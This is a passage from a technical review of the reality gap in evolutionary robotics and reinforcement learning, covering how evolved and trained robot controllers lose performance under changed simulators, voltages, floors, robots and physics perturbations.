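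This fits the view that EvoStick overfits whichever model it uses, and that model B predicts better because it differs from the design model. It is also strong evidence against the idea that model A was simply a bad simulator and model B a good one. Ligot (2023), in a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes the reality gap as a generalization problem like the one in machine learning.

Accuracy may still matter despite the result of this check. Both models have the same simplified contacts and the same friction, so designing a controller in either one could not prepare it for errors in those. Model B's predictions for evolved networks still had a median error of 1.0, which suggests that changing the noise reproduces only part of the loss. With ten controllers per task and design model, the check could also have missed a small benefit.

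The experiment also does not test Jakobi's remedy of varying the simulator from trial to trial. Model B has one fixed set of noise levels, and a network can adapt to those just as closely. A natural next experiment would be to draw a new model from the ranges for every trial during evolution, then run the resulting EvoStick networks on the robots.

### Where the predictions fail

The pseudo-realities work well for comparing controllers from different families but poorly for those from the same family. Ligot and Birattari compared 43,520 pairs of controllers. The table shows the share of pairs placed in the right order, split by whether both controllers came from the same family.

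| Model used for the prediction | Different families | Same family |
|---|---|---|
| Design model (A) | 51% | 45% |
| Chosen pseudo-reality (B) | 67% | 46% |
| One random model | 60% | 45% |

In about 62% of pairs, both controllers came from the same family, and for these pairs a pseudo-reality was no real improvement. An experimenter could use model B to choose between an evolved network and a modular controller, but might do as well by always choosing the modular one. Model B would hardly help an experimenter pick the best of 20 evolved networks.

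Prediction is difficult partly because controllers of the same family have similar real scores, and most ran only once on the robots. But this noise would pull the share of correct predictions towards 50%, not below it. Overfitting could explain the result for model A, if the networks that fit it best did worst in reality, but it does not explain why model B also fell below 50%. Ties may have contributed, since several poor swarms can earn the same score, such as zero items, and a tie may count as a wrong prediction.

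Testing each controller on more random models and taking the median score helped up to a point. With 50 models, the median error fell to 0.295 and the share of controller pairs ranked in the right order rose to 53%. With 500, the ranking was significantly worse than with 50 and about as good as with ten. Adding models makes the median over the chosen ranges more exact, but that median still differs from the real score. None of the numbers of random models tested did better than model B alone.

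The researchers also tested whether a pseudo-reality predicts better when it is further from the design model. They divided the difference in each of the five noise parameters by the largest difference possible in that direction, then summed the results to get a distance between 0 and 5. Over 30 random models per controller, this distance had almost no correlation with the error, the ranking or the regret (between −0.01 and 0.01). Model B is 1.59 from model A, closer than the average random model at 2.5, yet it predicts better than one random model. An experimenter therefore can't pick a good pseudo-reality by distance alone. However, the error for evolved networks did fall as distance increased, while the error for modular controllers hardly changed.

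All these data come from e-pucks. Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, extended the comparison to the Mercator, a robot about three times as large. The Mercator moves at up to 30 cm per second, compared with 10 for the e-puck in this experiment, but both robots' controllers receive the same kinds of readings and set two wheel speeds. The researchers enlarged the arena to match the Mercator and used EvoStick and Chocolate to design 120 controllers for swarms of three robots on three tasks. They then moved each robot's controllers to the other robot.

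In simulation, EvoStick's controllers were better than Chocolate's on the robot they had evolved for and worse on the other one. This is another rank inversion between two simulated settings, but here nobody had tuned the second setting to produce it. The controllers also lost performance when they moved between the physical robots, and Chocolate's again transferred better. Kegeleirs and colleagues got the best results by running the design method again for the new robot. Their analysis uses ranks across the three tasks, so it does not show how large the losses were.

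### Evolved signals in a simulator with friction and inertia

Changing the laws of motion alters a simulation more than adding noise does. In 2026, Montes-Gonzalez studied how robots that evolved to communicate in a two-dimensional simulator behave in a three-dimensional one with friction, collisions and inertia. Communication makes the transfer harder, because a signal is useful only if the receiving robot can still act on it.

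Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, moved one pair of controllers from one simulator to another without evolving them further. Two e-puck-like robots, A and B, had to find food among obstacles in a square arena 1.5 metres wide. Each robot's network had internal feedback and received eight proximity readings, the direction of the food, a value that rose as the robot approached the food, and a warning when the robot was stuck. The network selected between moving forward, turning left or right, reversing and signalling.

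Translating these commands also caused problems. Robots in the two-dimensional simulator turned on the spot, but in an early version of the three-dimensional one they kept moving forward as they turned, so robots that tried to turn away from a wall slid along it instead. Montes-Gonzalez corrected this, repaired the signal input and adjusted how B's network received its distance from the food.

After these corrections, A came within 8 cm of the food, the limit for success, in one of 30 trials, and B never did. The recorded closeness values imply that A came within 9 cm in seven more trials, so a 9 cm limit would have raised its successes from one to eight. B would still have failed, because it never came closer than about 20 cm.

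To test whether the signal carried too little information, Montes-Gonzalez gave the receiving robot, B, its partner's direction instead of the food's during some signals. B's closest approach to the food improved in seven of the 30 trials and got slightly worse in four, but B still never reached the food. B's network therefore responded to the added information, and the remaining obstacle seems to have been moving in the new physics. The study did not measure the same controllers' success in two dimensions, so nobody can calculate a normalized drop. It also tested only one pair of controllers, which may not be typical.

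*Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) reports better results for a pair of controllers that evolved for another 150 generations in the new simulator, with three-dimensional physics. The pair's success therefore measures adaptation by evolution, not robustness. In trials of 6,000 physics steps (25 seconds), role A reached the food about half the time and role B about 70% of the time. In two dimensions, both roles almost always succeeded.

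The time limit explains part of the gap. When it rose from 2,000 to 6,000 steps, A's success rate went from 16% to 53% and B's from 21% to 73%, with no sign of levelling off. Friction and collisions slow the robots, so a limit that is generous in one simulator can be too short in another, where robots that would have succeeded with more time are counted as failures.

The signal kept some of its effect. Stuck robots got free at 12.2% of decision points when they heard a signal and at 1.5% when they did not. The effect was larger in two dimensions. But robots hear a signal only after their partner has found the food, so the two groups of decisions may differ in other ways. Many of the decisions also come from the same long stall. Switching the signal off made no detectable difference to how often either robot reached the food, so its practical value in the new simulator was small.

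Turning mostly one way caused no visible problems in the two-dimensional simulator, but with three-dimensional physics it coincided with long one-sided turns and stalls. Montes-Gonzalez links this bias to role B's stronger weights for right turns. Role B still succeeded more often than role A, so the bias cannot explain the difference in their success.

Both studies gave the robots the direction of the food, which may have made the signal nearly redundant. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) tested this with robots evolved directly in three dimensions. When the robots had a compass pointing to the food, signalling disappeared during evolution. Without the compass, three runs in a one-metre arena produced three strategies with nearly the same fitness, measured as the share of time spent on the food. In one run, a robot signalled when it was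 on the food. In another, the robots signalled almost constantly, so that each could find the other. In the third, they did not signal.

The finished controllers were then tested in conditions that had not occurred during evolution. Unequal, noisy motors or three times the normal sensor noise reduced fitness by less than 15% in every run. Evolved networks are therefore not always as sensitive to noise as EvoStick's, although model B raises light-sensor noise eighteenfold, far more than the threefold increase here. In an arena 1.5 metres wide, with longer trials, the robots that signalled on the food lost 5% of their fitness, the constant signallers 23% and the silent robots 36%.

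Specialists evolved in the large arena provide a reference for these losses. When tested in the large arena, robots that signalled on the food scored about 0.56 if they had evolved in the small arena and 0.55 if they had evolved in the large one. Silent robots scored about 0.37 and 0.39 respectively, so their 36% loss came mainly from the harder search. Constant signallers from the small arena scored about 0.46, twice the 0.23 of those evolved in the large one. Each strategy appeared in only one run per arena, so some of these differences may come from the particular run rather than the strategy.

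## Tests on physical robots

A physical robot is a more demanding test than a second simulator because it also differs from the training simulator in ways that nobody thought to program. However, the experimenter controls less of what changes. Some experimenters regain control by evolving controllers in several versions of a simulator and running them all on the same robot. Others change a known property of the robot, such as its supply voltage, and measure the same controller's performance before and after.

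### Too little noise and too much

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, measured how much a real Khepera robot's sensor readings and wheel speeds fluctuate. They then evolved controllers in simulation with no noise, with noise at the measured level, or with noise at twice the measured standard deviation.

The rest of the simulator stayed the same. The researchers had fitted its equations for wheel movement, infrared reflections and lamplight to measurements from the real robot. This fitting is easier for a small robot with accurate motors than for most other robots. In one task, the robot had to drive fast and straight around a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena. The researchers did five evolutionary runs for each combination of task and noise level,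 30 in all. Each run had only 1,000 fitness evaluations, and each evaluation averaged two trials of 20 simulated seconds.

The researchers then ran the evolved networks on the real Khepera and gave each one two marks out of ten, one for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated behaviour. The table gives the averages.

| Simulated noise | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Light: quality | Light: match |
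|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Measured level | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Controllers evolved with measured noise had the closest match in both tasks. Each group had only five controllers per task, so the advantage in either task alone could be due to chance. Across both tasks, the ten controllers evolved with measured noise averaged 7.9 for match, compared with 5.9 for those evolved without noise and 6.1 for those evolved with double noise. These gaps are about 2.5 to 3 times their standard errors. However, the marks are subjective, and the people who designed the experiment gave them.

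One of the networks evolved without noise depended on perfect repetition. In simulation, the robot drove around the arena forever by turning through exactly 90 degrees each time. Identical situations always produced identical turns, so the robot stayed on a safe circuit even though its network did not respond to obstacles on one side. On the real Khepera, no two turns were quite the same, so the robot could not settle into the circuit and ran into objects on its blind side.

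A light seeker evolved with double noise failed on the physical robot because it relied on that noise to move forward. Its network used two light sensors, one on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. The network sorted sensor readings into bands, and when the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings fell into the lowest band, which was too weak to drive the wheels. In simulation, the strong noise occasionally pushed both readings into a higher band at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were too steady for this to happen, so the robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

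This second kind of failure was rare. Of the ten controllers evolved with double noise, only this one scored below 5 for match, and most of the others behaved less noisily or less responsively than in simulation. Constant excess noise can therefore produce a controller that needs it, as Jakobi later argued, but it usually did not here. Similarly, Carvalho and Nolfi found that controllers evolved with strong motor noise kept working when the noise almost vanished.

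The simulated noise did not have to be right in every detail. Jakobi and colleagues used a simple bell-shaped distribution and ignored the differences between individual sensors, yet as far as they could see, one of their light seekers behaved identically in simulation and on the real robot. The best behaviour in simulation also came at the measured noise level, but they regard this as a coincidence. Without noise, evolution favoured strategies that did very well or very badly depending on the starting position. With double the measured noise, two trials were too few to tell good controllers from lucky ones.

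### Slower motors

In *Constructing Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots using the ENSO Neuroevolution Approach*, Valsalam, Hiller and colleagues (2012) limited the speed of a four-legged robot's motors. Each leg has one motor that rotates it continuously around a tilted axis, so the foot touches the ground during part of every turn. They compared an evolved neural network with a hand-coded controller that produced a similar trot.

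The hand-coded controller follows a timetable of leg positions. It measures how far each leg is ahead of or behind the timetable and slows it down or speeds it up. The evolved network has no timetable and consists of four modules, one for each leg. Each module reads the angles of all four legs before setting the speed of its own leg.

With the maximum motor speed cut by 10%, the hand-coded walker failed because its legs could no longer keep up with the timetable and fell out of step. The evolved network still kept the legs in step after a cut of 60%, because all four slowed down together. In another test, one leg started half a turn out of place. The network corrected this in about two seconds, while the hand-coded controller took more than 30 seconds, and the robot walked in a zigzag until then.

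These results are better evidence about the two designs than about evolution. A human programmer could also write a controller in which the legs adjust to one another, and Valsalam and colleagues acknowledge that slowing the timetable would fix the fault, although finding the fastest workable timetable is hard. The network had also evolved with simulated motors whose speeds deviated from the commanded speeds with a standard deviation of 20%. A shortfall of 10% was well within that variation, but a shortfall of 60% in all four motors at once was far outside it.

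The evidence consists of recorded leg angles, not distances walked. A robot whose legs stay in step but turn at less than half speed probably covers much less ground, so the network's relative fitness after the 60% cut could be low even though its gait was intact.

The network did not compensate for every fault. *Evolving Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots*, a page of videos by Valsalam and Miikkulainen, reports that disabling the left rear leg made the robot curve to one side under both the hand-coded controller and the network evolved with four working legs. To make the robot walk straight, the researchers disabled the same leg in the simulator and evolved a new network. That network produced the same gait on the real robot with three working legs as in simulation, but it was specialized for this fault.

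### A lower supply voltage

Nygaard and colleagues measured how much speed a four-legged robot lost when its voltage dropped. They evolved the gaits directly on the robot, which avoided simulator errors. Each candidate was a list of ten numbers, eight for the movement of the legs and two for the lengths of their motorized segments. Selection rewarded both speed and stability, and each of the three runs tested only 64 candidates.

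The researchers evolved the gaits at 14.8 volts. At 12 volts, the motors' top speed falls from 78 to 63 revolutions per minute and their maximum torque from 7.3 to 6.0 newton metres, both by just under a fifth. The researchers picked five gaits of different speeds and ran each ten times at each voltage. In the last column, a positive change means the robot shook less.

| Speed at 14.8 V (m/min) | Speed at 12 V (m/min) | Change in speed | Change in stability |
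|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.64 | −1.9% | +8.2% |
| 2.80 | 2.62 | −6.5% | +6.4% |
| 5.54 | 4.54 | −18.0% | −12.8% |
| 7.15 | 4.60 | −35.7% | −14.9% |
| 8.96 | 5.59 | −37.6% | −16.7% |

All the changes except the slowest gait's loss of speed are statistically significant. A lucky score during evolution explains none of the fastest gait's loss of speed. The gait scored 8.78 metres per minute during evolution and averaged slightly more, 8.96, when the researchers retested it at the original voltage on another day.

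If the lower voltage only slowed the motors, a gait would lose at most about 19% of its speed. The two fastest gaits lost twice that. Nygaard and colleagues saw the less stable gaits stumble and miss steps, so these gaits lost speed to missteps as well as to slower motors. The two slowest gaits didn't need the motors' full speed and became steadier, perhaps because weaker motors jolt the body less.

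Like the hand-coded walker of Valsalam and colleagues, these gaits have fixed timing. The controller sends the legs a set sequence of target positions and does not slow down when they lag behind. This may be why the fast gaits' performance fell so much. A controller that delayed each new target until the legs caught up might have lost less, but the experiment did not include one.

The fastest gait at full voltage was still the fastest at 12 volts, but the second-fastest lost most of its advantage over the middle gait. Its lead fell from 1.61 metres per minute at full voltage to 0.06 at reduced voltage.

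Nygaard and colleagues evolved some robots at 12 volts, which helps show how much of the speed lost by gaits evolved at 14.8 volts is due to weaker motors and how much to the gaits themselves. The fastest robot evolved at 12 volts walked at just over 6 metres per minute. The fastest gait evolved at 14.8 volts reached 5.59 metres per minute when run at 12 volts. This was 38% slower than at 14.8 volts, but still about nine tenths of the best speed known to be possible at 12 volts. Most of the loss therefore came from the weaker motors, unless a longer search would have found much faster gaits at 12 volts. Evolving again at 12 volts seems to have improved stability more than speed. At moderate speeds, the robots evolved at 12 volts were about as fast and stable as robots with full power, whereas the fast gaits from 14.8 volts became less stable at 12 volts.

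### New floors

In a follow-up, *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020), Nygaard, Martin and colleagues evolved gaits and leg lengths five times on a hard carpet and five times on a soft one, both with a fine texture. Each run had 256 evaluations, and they alternated between the carpets so that wear on the robot would affect both groups equally.

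Evolution produced different robots on the two carpets. On the hard carpet, the length of the lower leg segment varied over the whole available range. On the soft one, only one robot used more than 40% of the available extension. Speeds above 15 metres per minute occurred only on the hard carpet. Nygaard and colleagues suggest that longer legs give more speed for the same joint movement, but that walking on a soft surface takes more torque.

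They then chose six robots at random from each group and tested each one 20 times on four carpets, two of which were new and coarse. They rescaled speed and stability to run from 0 to 1 and calculated how far each robot's averages on one carpet were from its averages on another. The table gives the mean distance over all 12 robots.

| Carpets compared | Difference in performance |
|---|---|
| Soft fine and soft coarse | 0.048 |
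| Hard fine and hard coarse | 0.053 |
| Hard fine and soft fine | 0.073 |
| Soft fine and hard coarse | 0.082 |
| Hard coarse and soft coarse | 0.106 |
| Hard fine and soft coarse | 0.108 |

Performance differed least between carpets of the same hardness. Nygaard and colleagues conclude that evolved robots transfer better to surfaces that resemble the one they evolved on. The results support the weaker claim that hardness affected these robots more than texture did. The differences are reported as distances, which don't show on which carpet a robot did better. The averages also combine robots from both carpets. A gait that evolved on neither carpet might show the same pattern, because two soft carpets affect walking in similar ways.

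To show that the robots had specialized, the experimenters would have to compare the two groups on the same new carpets. If they had specialized, robots from the soft carpet would do better than those from the hard carpet on the coarse soft carpet, and worse on the coarse hard one. The robots compared would also need to have similar speeds, because each group ranged from slow and steady to fast and shaky.

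### Predicting which controllers will transfer

Tests on hardware can also guide evolution while most of the search takes place in simulation. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed one such method, the transferability approach. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes it briefly. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis's four-legged robot, whose best simulated gait failed in reality while others worked almost as predicted, comes from research on this method.

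The robot has eight motors, each following a sine wave. Two numbers between 0 and 1 define the gait by setting the resting angle of the legs and the size of their swing. Over ten evolutionary runs in simulation, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in ten seconds. The same gaits averaged 411 mm on the real robot, a drop of 68%. The standard deviation of the real distances was 425 mm, larger than the mean, so some gaits transferred much better than others.

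Because a gait has only two parameters, the researchers could map how far the robot walks over the full range of both. They ran 5,500 trials each in simulation and on the real robot, and interpolated between them. The simulated map has four main peaks, while the real one seems to have a single important one. The two maps agree on only a small area of high performance, but that area contains many gaits that cover more than 900 mm in both simulation and reality, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was therefore good enough for finding a good gait, if the evolutionary algorithm could learn which of the simulator's predictions were reliable.

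The method learns this from a few real trials:

1. Evolve a population of 40 gaits in simulation, and describe each one by its simulated distance, the average height of the robot's body and its final heading.
2. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the rest of the population on the real robot.
3. Compare the real path with the simulated one. The closer they are, the higher the gait's transferability.
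4. Estimate the transferability of all the untested gaits from those tested so far.
5. Select gaits for both simulated distance and estimated transferability.
6. After 200 generations, choose the gait with the greatest simulated distance among those whose estimated transferability exceeds a chosen limit.

The estimate in step 4 is a weighted average of the measured values tᵢ,

T(x) = Σ wᵢtᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

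in which a tested gait has a larger weight wᵢ the more its simulated behaviour resembles that of gait x. If a gait that bounces high above the ground transfers badly, the estimate falls for other bouncing gaits too. Both goals in step 5 are necessary, since a robot that stands still is easy to simulate accurately but goes nowhere.

Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting the real distance from the trials is harder to learn than predicting where the simulator goes wrong. A predictor of distance would have to reproduce the mechanics of walking, while a simple rule, such as distrusting gaits with high-frequency movements, may be enough to recognize where the simulator is inaccurate.

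The transferability approach used about ten trials on the robot and found gaits that walked significantly farther in reality than those from any of the other methods. One alternative evolved gaits directly on the robot in 20 trials. Another improved the best simulated gait with ten steps of local search on the robot, but the result still covered much less distance than the transferability approach's gaits. Two more used real trials to predict how far a gait would walk, and they did not significantly outperform direct evolution.

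The transferability approach avoids even good gaits if the simulator models them badly. It did not find the best gait on the real map, which covers about 1,500 mm. If most fast gaits depend on slipping, bouncing or balancing, a robot restricted to well-simulated movements may have to walk slowly. The loss was acceptable in this example because the simulator modelled many good gaits well, but a harder task might not have any such gaits.

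The transferability estimate applies to one robot on one floor, so a gait with high transferability is not necessarily robust and may still fail on ice or with a weak battery. Selecting for transferability may improve robustness indirectly, because Mouret and colleagues note that unstable gaits are harder to simulate and more sensitive to small errors, and the least stable gaits in the voltage test also lost the most speed. But nobody in these experiments changed the robot after choosing the gait.

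*Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, by Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, applied the approach to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) mentions its use in helping a six-legged robot recover from damage. A review, *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), describes a procedure for designing machines from living tissue that adds a separate test of robustness. One filter addresses fragility by disturbing the simulated designs' control systems with noise. Another addresses errors in the simulator by measuring the performance of designs built in reality and returning the results to the simulation as constraints.

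### Better algorithms on real swarms

If evolved controllers fail in reality because the search was too weak, a better evolutionary algorithm should help. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested this with swarms of 20 e-pucks in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. They compared nine neuroevolutionary methods: two versions of CMA-ES, two of xNES, four of NEAT, and the plain algorithm EvoStick. For reference, they also tested the modular method Chocolate and a random walk in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, then turns by a random amount.

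The five tasks were gathering on either of two black areas, gathering on one particular area, carrying items to a nest, entering a shelter, and passing through a gate in one direction. Each method designed ten controllers per task and had 200,000 simulation runs for each design. All the methods used the same simulator, with noisy sensors and motors and random starting positions, which are standard precautions against the reality gap.

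In simulation, all the neural networks clearly beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, the networks from all nine methods did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The few differences between the evolutionary algorithms in simulation disappeared, and CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT had no practical advantage over EvoStick.

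The random walk scored about the same in simulation and in reality. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the networks had overfitted to it. The random walk is a useful control because no search had adapted it to the simulator's flaws, but it is also very undemanding. A robot that keeps turning away from obstacles may rarely encounter the situations that the simulator models badly, so the random walk's stable score is weaker evidence of accuracy than Chocolate's good results on the same robots.

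The robots' movements point to two such situations. Real robots got stuck against the walls and each other, while simulated ones slipped past, probably because the simulator models this kind of friction poorly. The simulated robots moved in orderly circles, but some real ones followed squashed, irregular paths. Sensors and motors vary slightly from one real e-puck to another, whereas the simulated robots were identical in design. Both problems grew worse when many robots crowded into one area. Ligot and Birattari's pseudo-reality left friction unchanged, so it could not have reproduced the sticking.

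These results seem to contradict the simulated comparisons in which Pagliuca and Nolfi found CMA-ES and xNES clearly better than a simple strategy and NEAT. The reality gap cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the advanced algorithms had no relevant advantage in Hasselmann and colleagues' simulations either. Some of it must come from the tasks, the networks or the settings. One obvious difference is the number of trials, which was 32 million in a pole-balancing run, 160 times as many as in a swarm design. EvoStick's networks also have only 50 weights, which may have left the advanced algorithms little room to improve on simpler ones.

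Even a clear advantage in simulation might not have carried over to the robots. Pagliuca and Nolfi tested their pole-balancing controllers from new starting states but with unchanged physics. In such tests, a higher score reflects greater skill, so a stronger search helps. When the physics also changes, part of a high score may come from exploiting the simulator's physics, and a stronger search can find more to exploit. CMA-ES can therefore score higher in simulation without producing controllers that work better on robots.

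The poor scores on real robots also make differences between the algorithms hard to detect, since there is little room to differ if every method is only slightly better than a random walk. An experimenter could look for a hidden advantage by varying friction and the differences between robots from trial to trial during evolution. If CMA-ES then beat EvoStick on real e-pucks, overfitting had been hiding the benefit of its search, whereas another tie would make the tasks a more likely reason for the lack of difference.

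Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that work on robustness should come before further improvements to the search. They consider the most promising direction to be regularization, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training conditions. One form, early stopping, ends evolution before the score in simulation reaches its maximum. Earlier results suggested that this could reduce the drop in performance on real robots, but it is not yet reliable.

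### From one robot to another

Moving a controller to a different robot changes the body, sensors and motors all at once. Urzelai and Floreano moved learning networks from the Khepera to the larger Koala. Kegeleirs and colleagues exchanged controllers between the e-puck and the Mercator, which are more closely matched because their speed and sensor range are about the same in proportion to their size.

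Their tests also show that the reality gap depends on the robot. In simulation, e-pucks outperformed Mercators with controllers from both EvoStick and Chocolate. The researchers expected this because both methods were originally designed for the e-puck. In the physical tests, e-pucks still outperformed Mercators with Chocolate, but Mercators outperformed e-pucks with EvoStick. How much performance a method loses on one physical robot therefore does not predict how much it will lose on another, even when both robots receive the same kinds of sensor readings and commands.

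This could happen even if neither robot's simulator is much better than the other's. EvoStick may have exploited more errors in the e-puck's simulator, or the Mercator's size and speed may have made similar errors less harmful. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations, and each controller had only one run in simulation and one in reality, on the robot it was designed for.

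A later journal article, *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* by Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues (2024), confirms the first study's conclusion that designing new controllers for the new robot works better than transferring the old ones to it. Designing new controllers is possible only when the designer knows which robot will run them and has a simulator for it.

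### Few trials and several changes at once

Time and wear limit how many trials a physical robot can complete. The 5,500 real trials behind the two-parameter gait map took more than 15 hours of walking, not counting the time between trials. On an even grid, that many trials would cover about 74 values of each parameter. At the same density, a gait with three parameters would need about 400,000 trials. This is one reason the gaits evolved on hardware in these tests have 10 or 18 parameters instead of the hundreds or thousands of weights in many neural networks. Results for such gaits may not apply to networks that respond to sensors.

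Running many trials on each controller does not make up for testing few controllers. In the voltage test, the fastest gait lost 3.37 metres per minute, about 50 times the standard error of the difference, so ten trials at each voltage were enough to measure that loss. But the test covered only five gaits, chosen for their different speeds, from three evolutionary runs, so it cannot show how often fast gaits lose a third of their speed or whether another evolutionary algorithm would produce gaits less sensitive to voltage.

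Many hardware tests also change several physical parameters together. Lowering the voltage reduced both the speed and the torque of the motors, so the test does not show which loss made the robots stumble. A soft carpet lets the feet sink in and may also alter their grip. In a simulator, the experimenter could lower only the torque or only the friction and repeat the trial from the same starting position. Some parameters, such as gravity, are hard to change at all on hardware. A heavier load makes a robot press harder on the floor but also adds inertia, so it is not equivalent to stronger gravity.

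Hardware tests also usually cover only a few settings. Two voltages and four carpets are too few to show whether performance falls gradually or collapses at some point in between. The voltage test, for example, does not show what would happen at 13 or 11 volts. Testing until the robot fails would show this, but a fall can damage the robot and so change its parameters for every later trial.

Simulation can help identify the cause of a failure seen on physical robots. In the swarm experiment, the researchers suspect that friction made the real robots cluster along the walls. They could test this by running the same networks in simulation and increasing only the friction between robots and walls. If the simulated robots then got stuck in the same places and lost about as much of their score, friction would be a likely cause. If they still slipped past each other, the cause would have to be something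 else, perhaps differences between individual robots, which the experimenter could vary next.

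## Comparison with controllers trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual way to train neural networks. Evolution compares randomly altered copies of a network, whereas gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward the controller collects. PPO, for example, makes a motor command more likely if it led to more reward than expected. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy a demonstrator's commands.

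Gradient descent uses the slope of the score with respect to the controller's weights, but not with respect to the physical parameters. If two controllers walk equally far on the training floor, gradient descent is no more likely than evolution to favour the one that can also walk on ice. The basic cause of fragility is therefore the same for both methods. A simulated walker trained with ordinary PPO, a gradient-based method, lost 84% of its reward when Lee and Yoon made its torso 20% heavier.

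Some earlier findings depend on evolution. A lucky trial can keep a mediocre controller in a population for many generations. PPO has no population, so luck can affect selection in a similar way only if the experimenter saves many versions of the network and picks the one with the best score. Repertoires of a thousand gaits also come from particular evolutionary algorithms, since most reinforcement learning runs return a single network.

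### Domain randomization

The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is domain randomization. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws the physical parameters p from a chosen distribution D, and the algorithm looks for the controller c with the highest

E[F(c, p)], with p drawn from D.

Milano and colleagues select for this same expected fitness when they vary slope and friction. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the method with some of the best-known results in robotics, including drones that beat human racing champions and walking robots.

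Evolutionary algorithms have to rank their candidates, so Pagliuca and Nolfi give a whole generation the same conditions to reduce the effect of luck. PPO, which doesn't rank candidates, can run one network in thousands of simulators at once and average the resulting weight changes, so one unlucky draw of parameters has little effect. New parameters in every episode are therefore normal in reinforcement learning, whereas new conditions in every generation hindered the simpler evolutionary algorithms.

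Refinements of domain randomization also resemble evolutionary methods. One version widens the parameter ranges as the controller improves. Another trains a second network to push the robot off balance, which shifts the objective from average performance towards worst-case performance.

In current practice, randomization is only one step. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend starting with a simulator that represents everything relevant to the task and reducing its errors as far as possible, then using randomization and similar methods to deal with the errors that remain. After training, the experimenter tests the controller on the real robot, adjusts the simulator based on the results and trains again.

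Measurements from the robot are often not enough to determine the physical parameters. When a robot pushes a block, a heavy block on a smooth table can accelerate at the same rate as a light block on a rough one. Statistical methods can estimate which combinations of mass and friction fit the measurements, and the experimenter can draw the training parameters from those combinations. This avoids training on combinations that don't fit, such as a heavy block on a rough table. In this simple example, a second push with a different force would make it possible to determine both the mass and the friction.

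### Trained controllers under changed physics

The broadest recent comparison covers 14 methods designed for robustness and six standard ones. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, trained controllers with each method, froze them and tested them under 220 changes to the physics, sensor readings, motor commands and other parts of the task. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

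Domain randomization gave the best results under changed physics and delayed commands. A method that trains against corrupted sensor readings did best under corrupted readings and also under altered motor commands, which it was not designed for. When Chen and colleagues combined several changes, even the strongest methods scored less than half their nominal score, and scores were lower than under any of the changes alone. Testing a controller by changing one parameter at a time can therefore overstate its robustness.

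The drop in performance can also differ widely between methods on the same task. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tests controllers trained on recorded data. After a mild change to how the robot's joints move, the score of the paper's method fell 19%, from 67.4 to 54.4, while the scores of two earlier methods fell by more than half. A mild change to the robot's body lowered the new method's score by 42% and the other two scores by 62% and 79%.

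*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) makes such losses easier to interpret. It scales a simulated walker's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value in steps of 0.1, to show where performance collapses. It also reports results within the familiar range, up to 20% from nominal, separately from those further out, so readers can see whether the collapse happens inside that range.

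Much larger networks are fragile too. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into commands for a simulated arm. It tested them under eleven changes, including weak motors, delayed commands and a hidden load of 35 newtons. In a separate test, every object was 100 times heavier but looked the same. The table gives success rates. The fourth column shows the RoboAda method, which corrects the commands but leaves the controller unchanged.

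| Controller | Weights | Eleven changes | Eleven changes, with RoboAda | Objects 100 times heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 2 billion | 25% | 73% | 58% |
| Fast-WAM | not stated | 24% | 52% | 55% |
| π₀ | 3 billion | 29% | 56% | 60% |
| π₀.₅ | 3 billion | 35% | 71% | 63% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 27% | 62% | 59% |

With normal objects, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.8% of trials. A hundredfold increase in mass is extreme, so the last column does not show how much a 10% increase would lower the success rate.

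RoboAda first works out which commands an intact robot would have needed to produce the movement that occurred. It then compares those commands with the ones it sent to estimate how the robot now responds. If the arm moves only half as far as it should, the method makes the next commands larger. These corrections raised the average success rate under the eleven changes from 27.8% to 62.9%. In many of the failures, the controller had therefore planned a suitable movement, but the changed arm did not carry it out. Because RoboAda makes the whole system adaptive, only the scores without it measure robustness.

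*RoboTwin-Phys* (2026) varies 13 physical attributes in a simulator for two-armed robots. According to Zhang and colleagues, success fell from 91.8% to 44.2% for Fast-WAM and from 76.8% to 31.6% for π₀.₅. The test also varied the table's geometry and the camera's position, so physics may not account for all of the loss. Changing only the appearance and layout of the scene lowered success by at most 6 percentage points.

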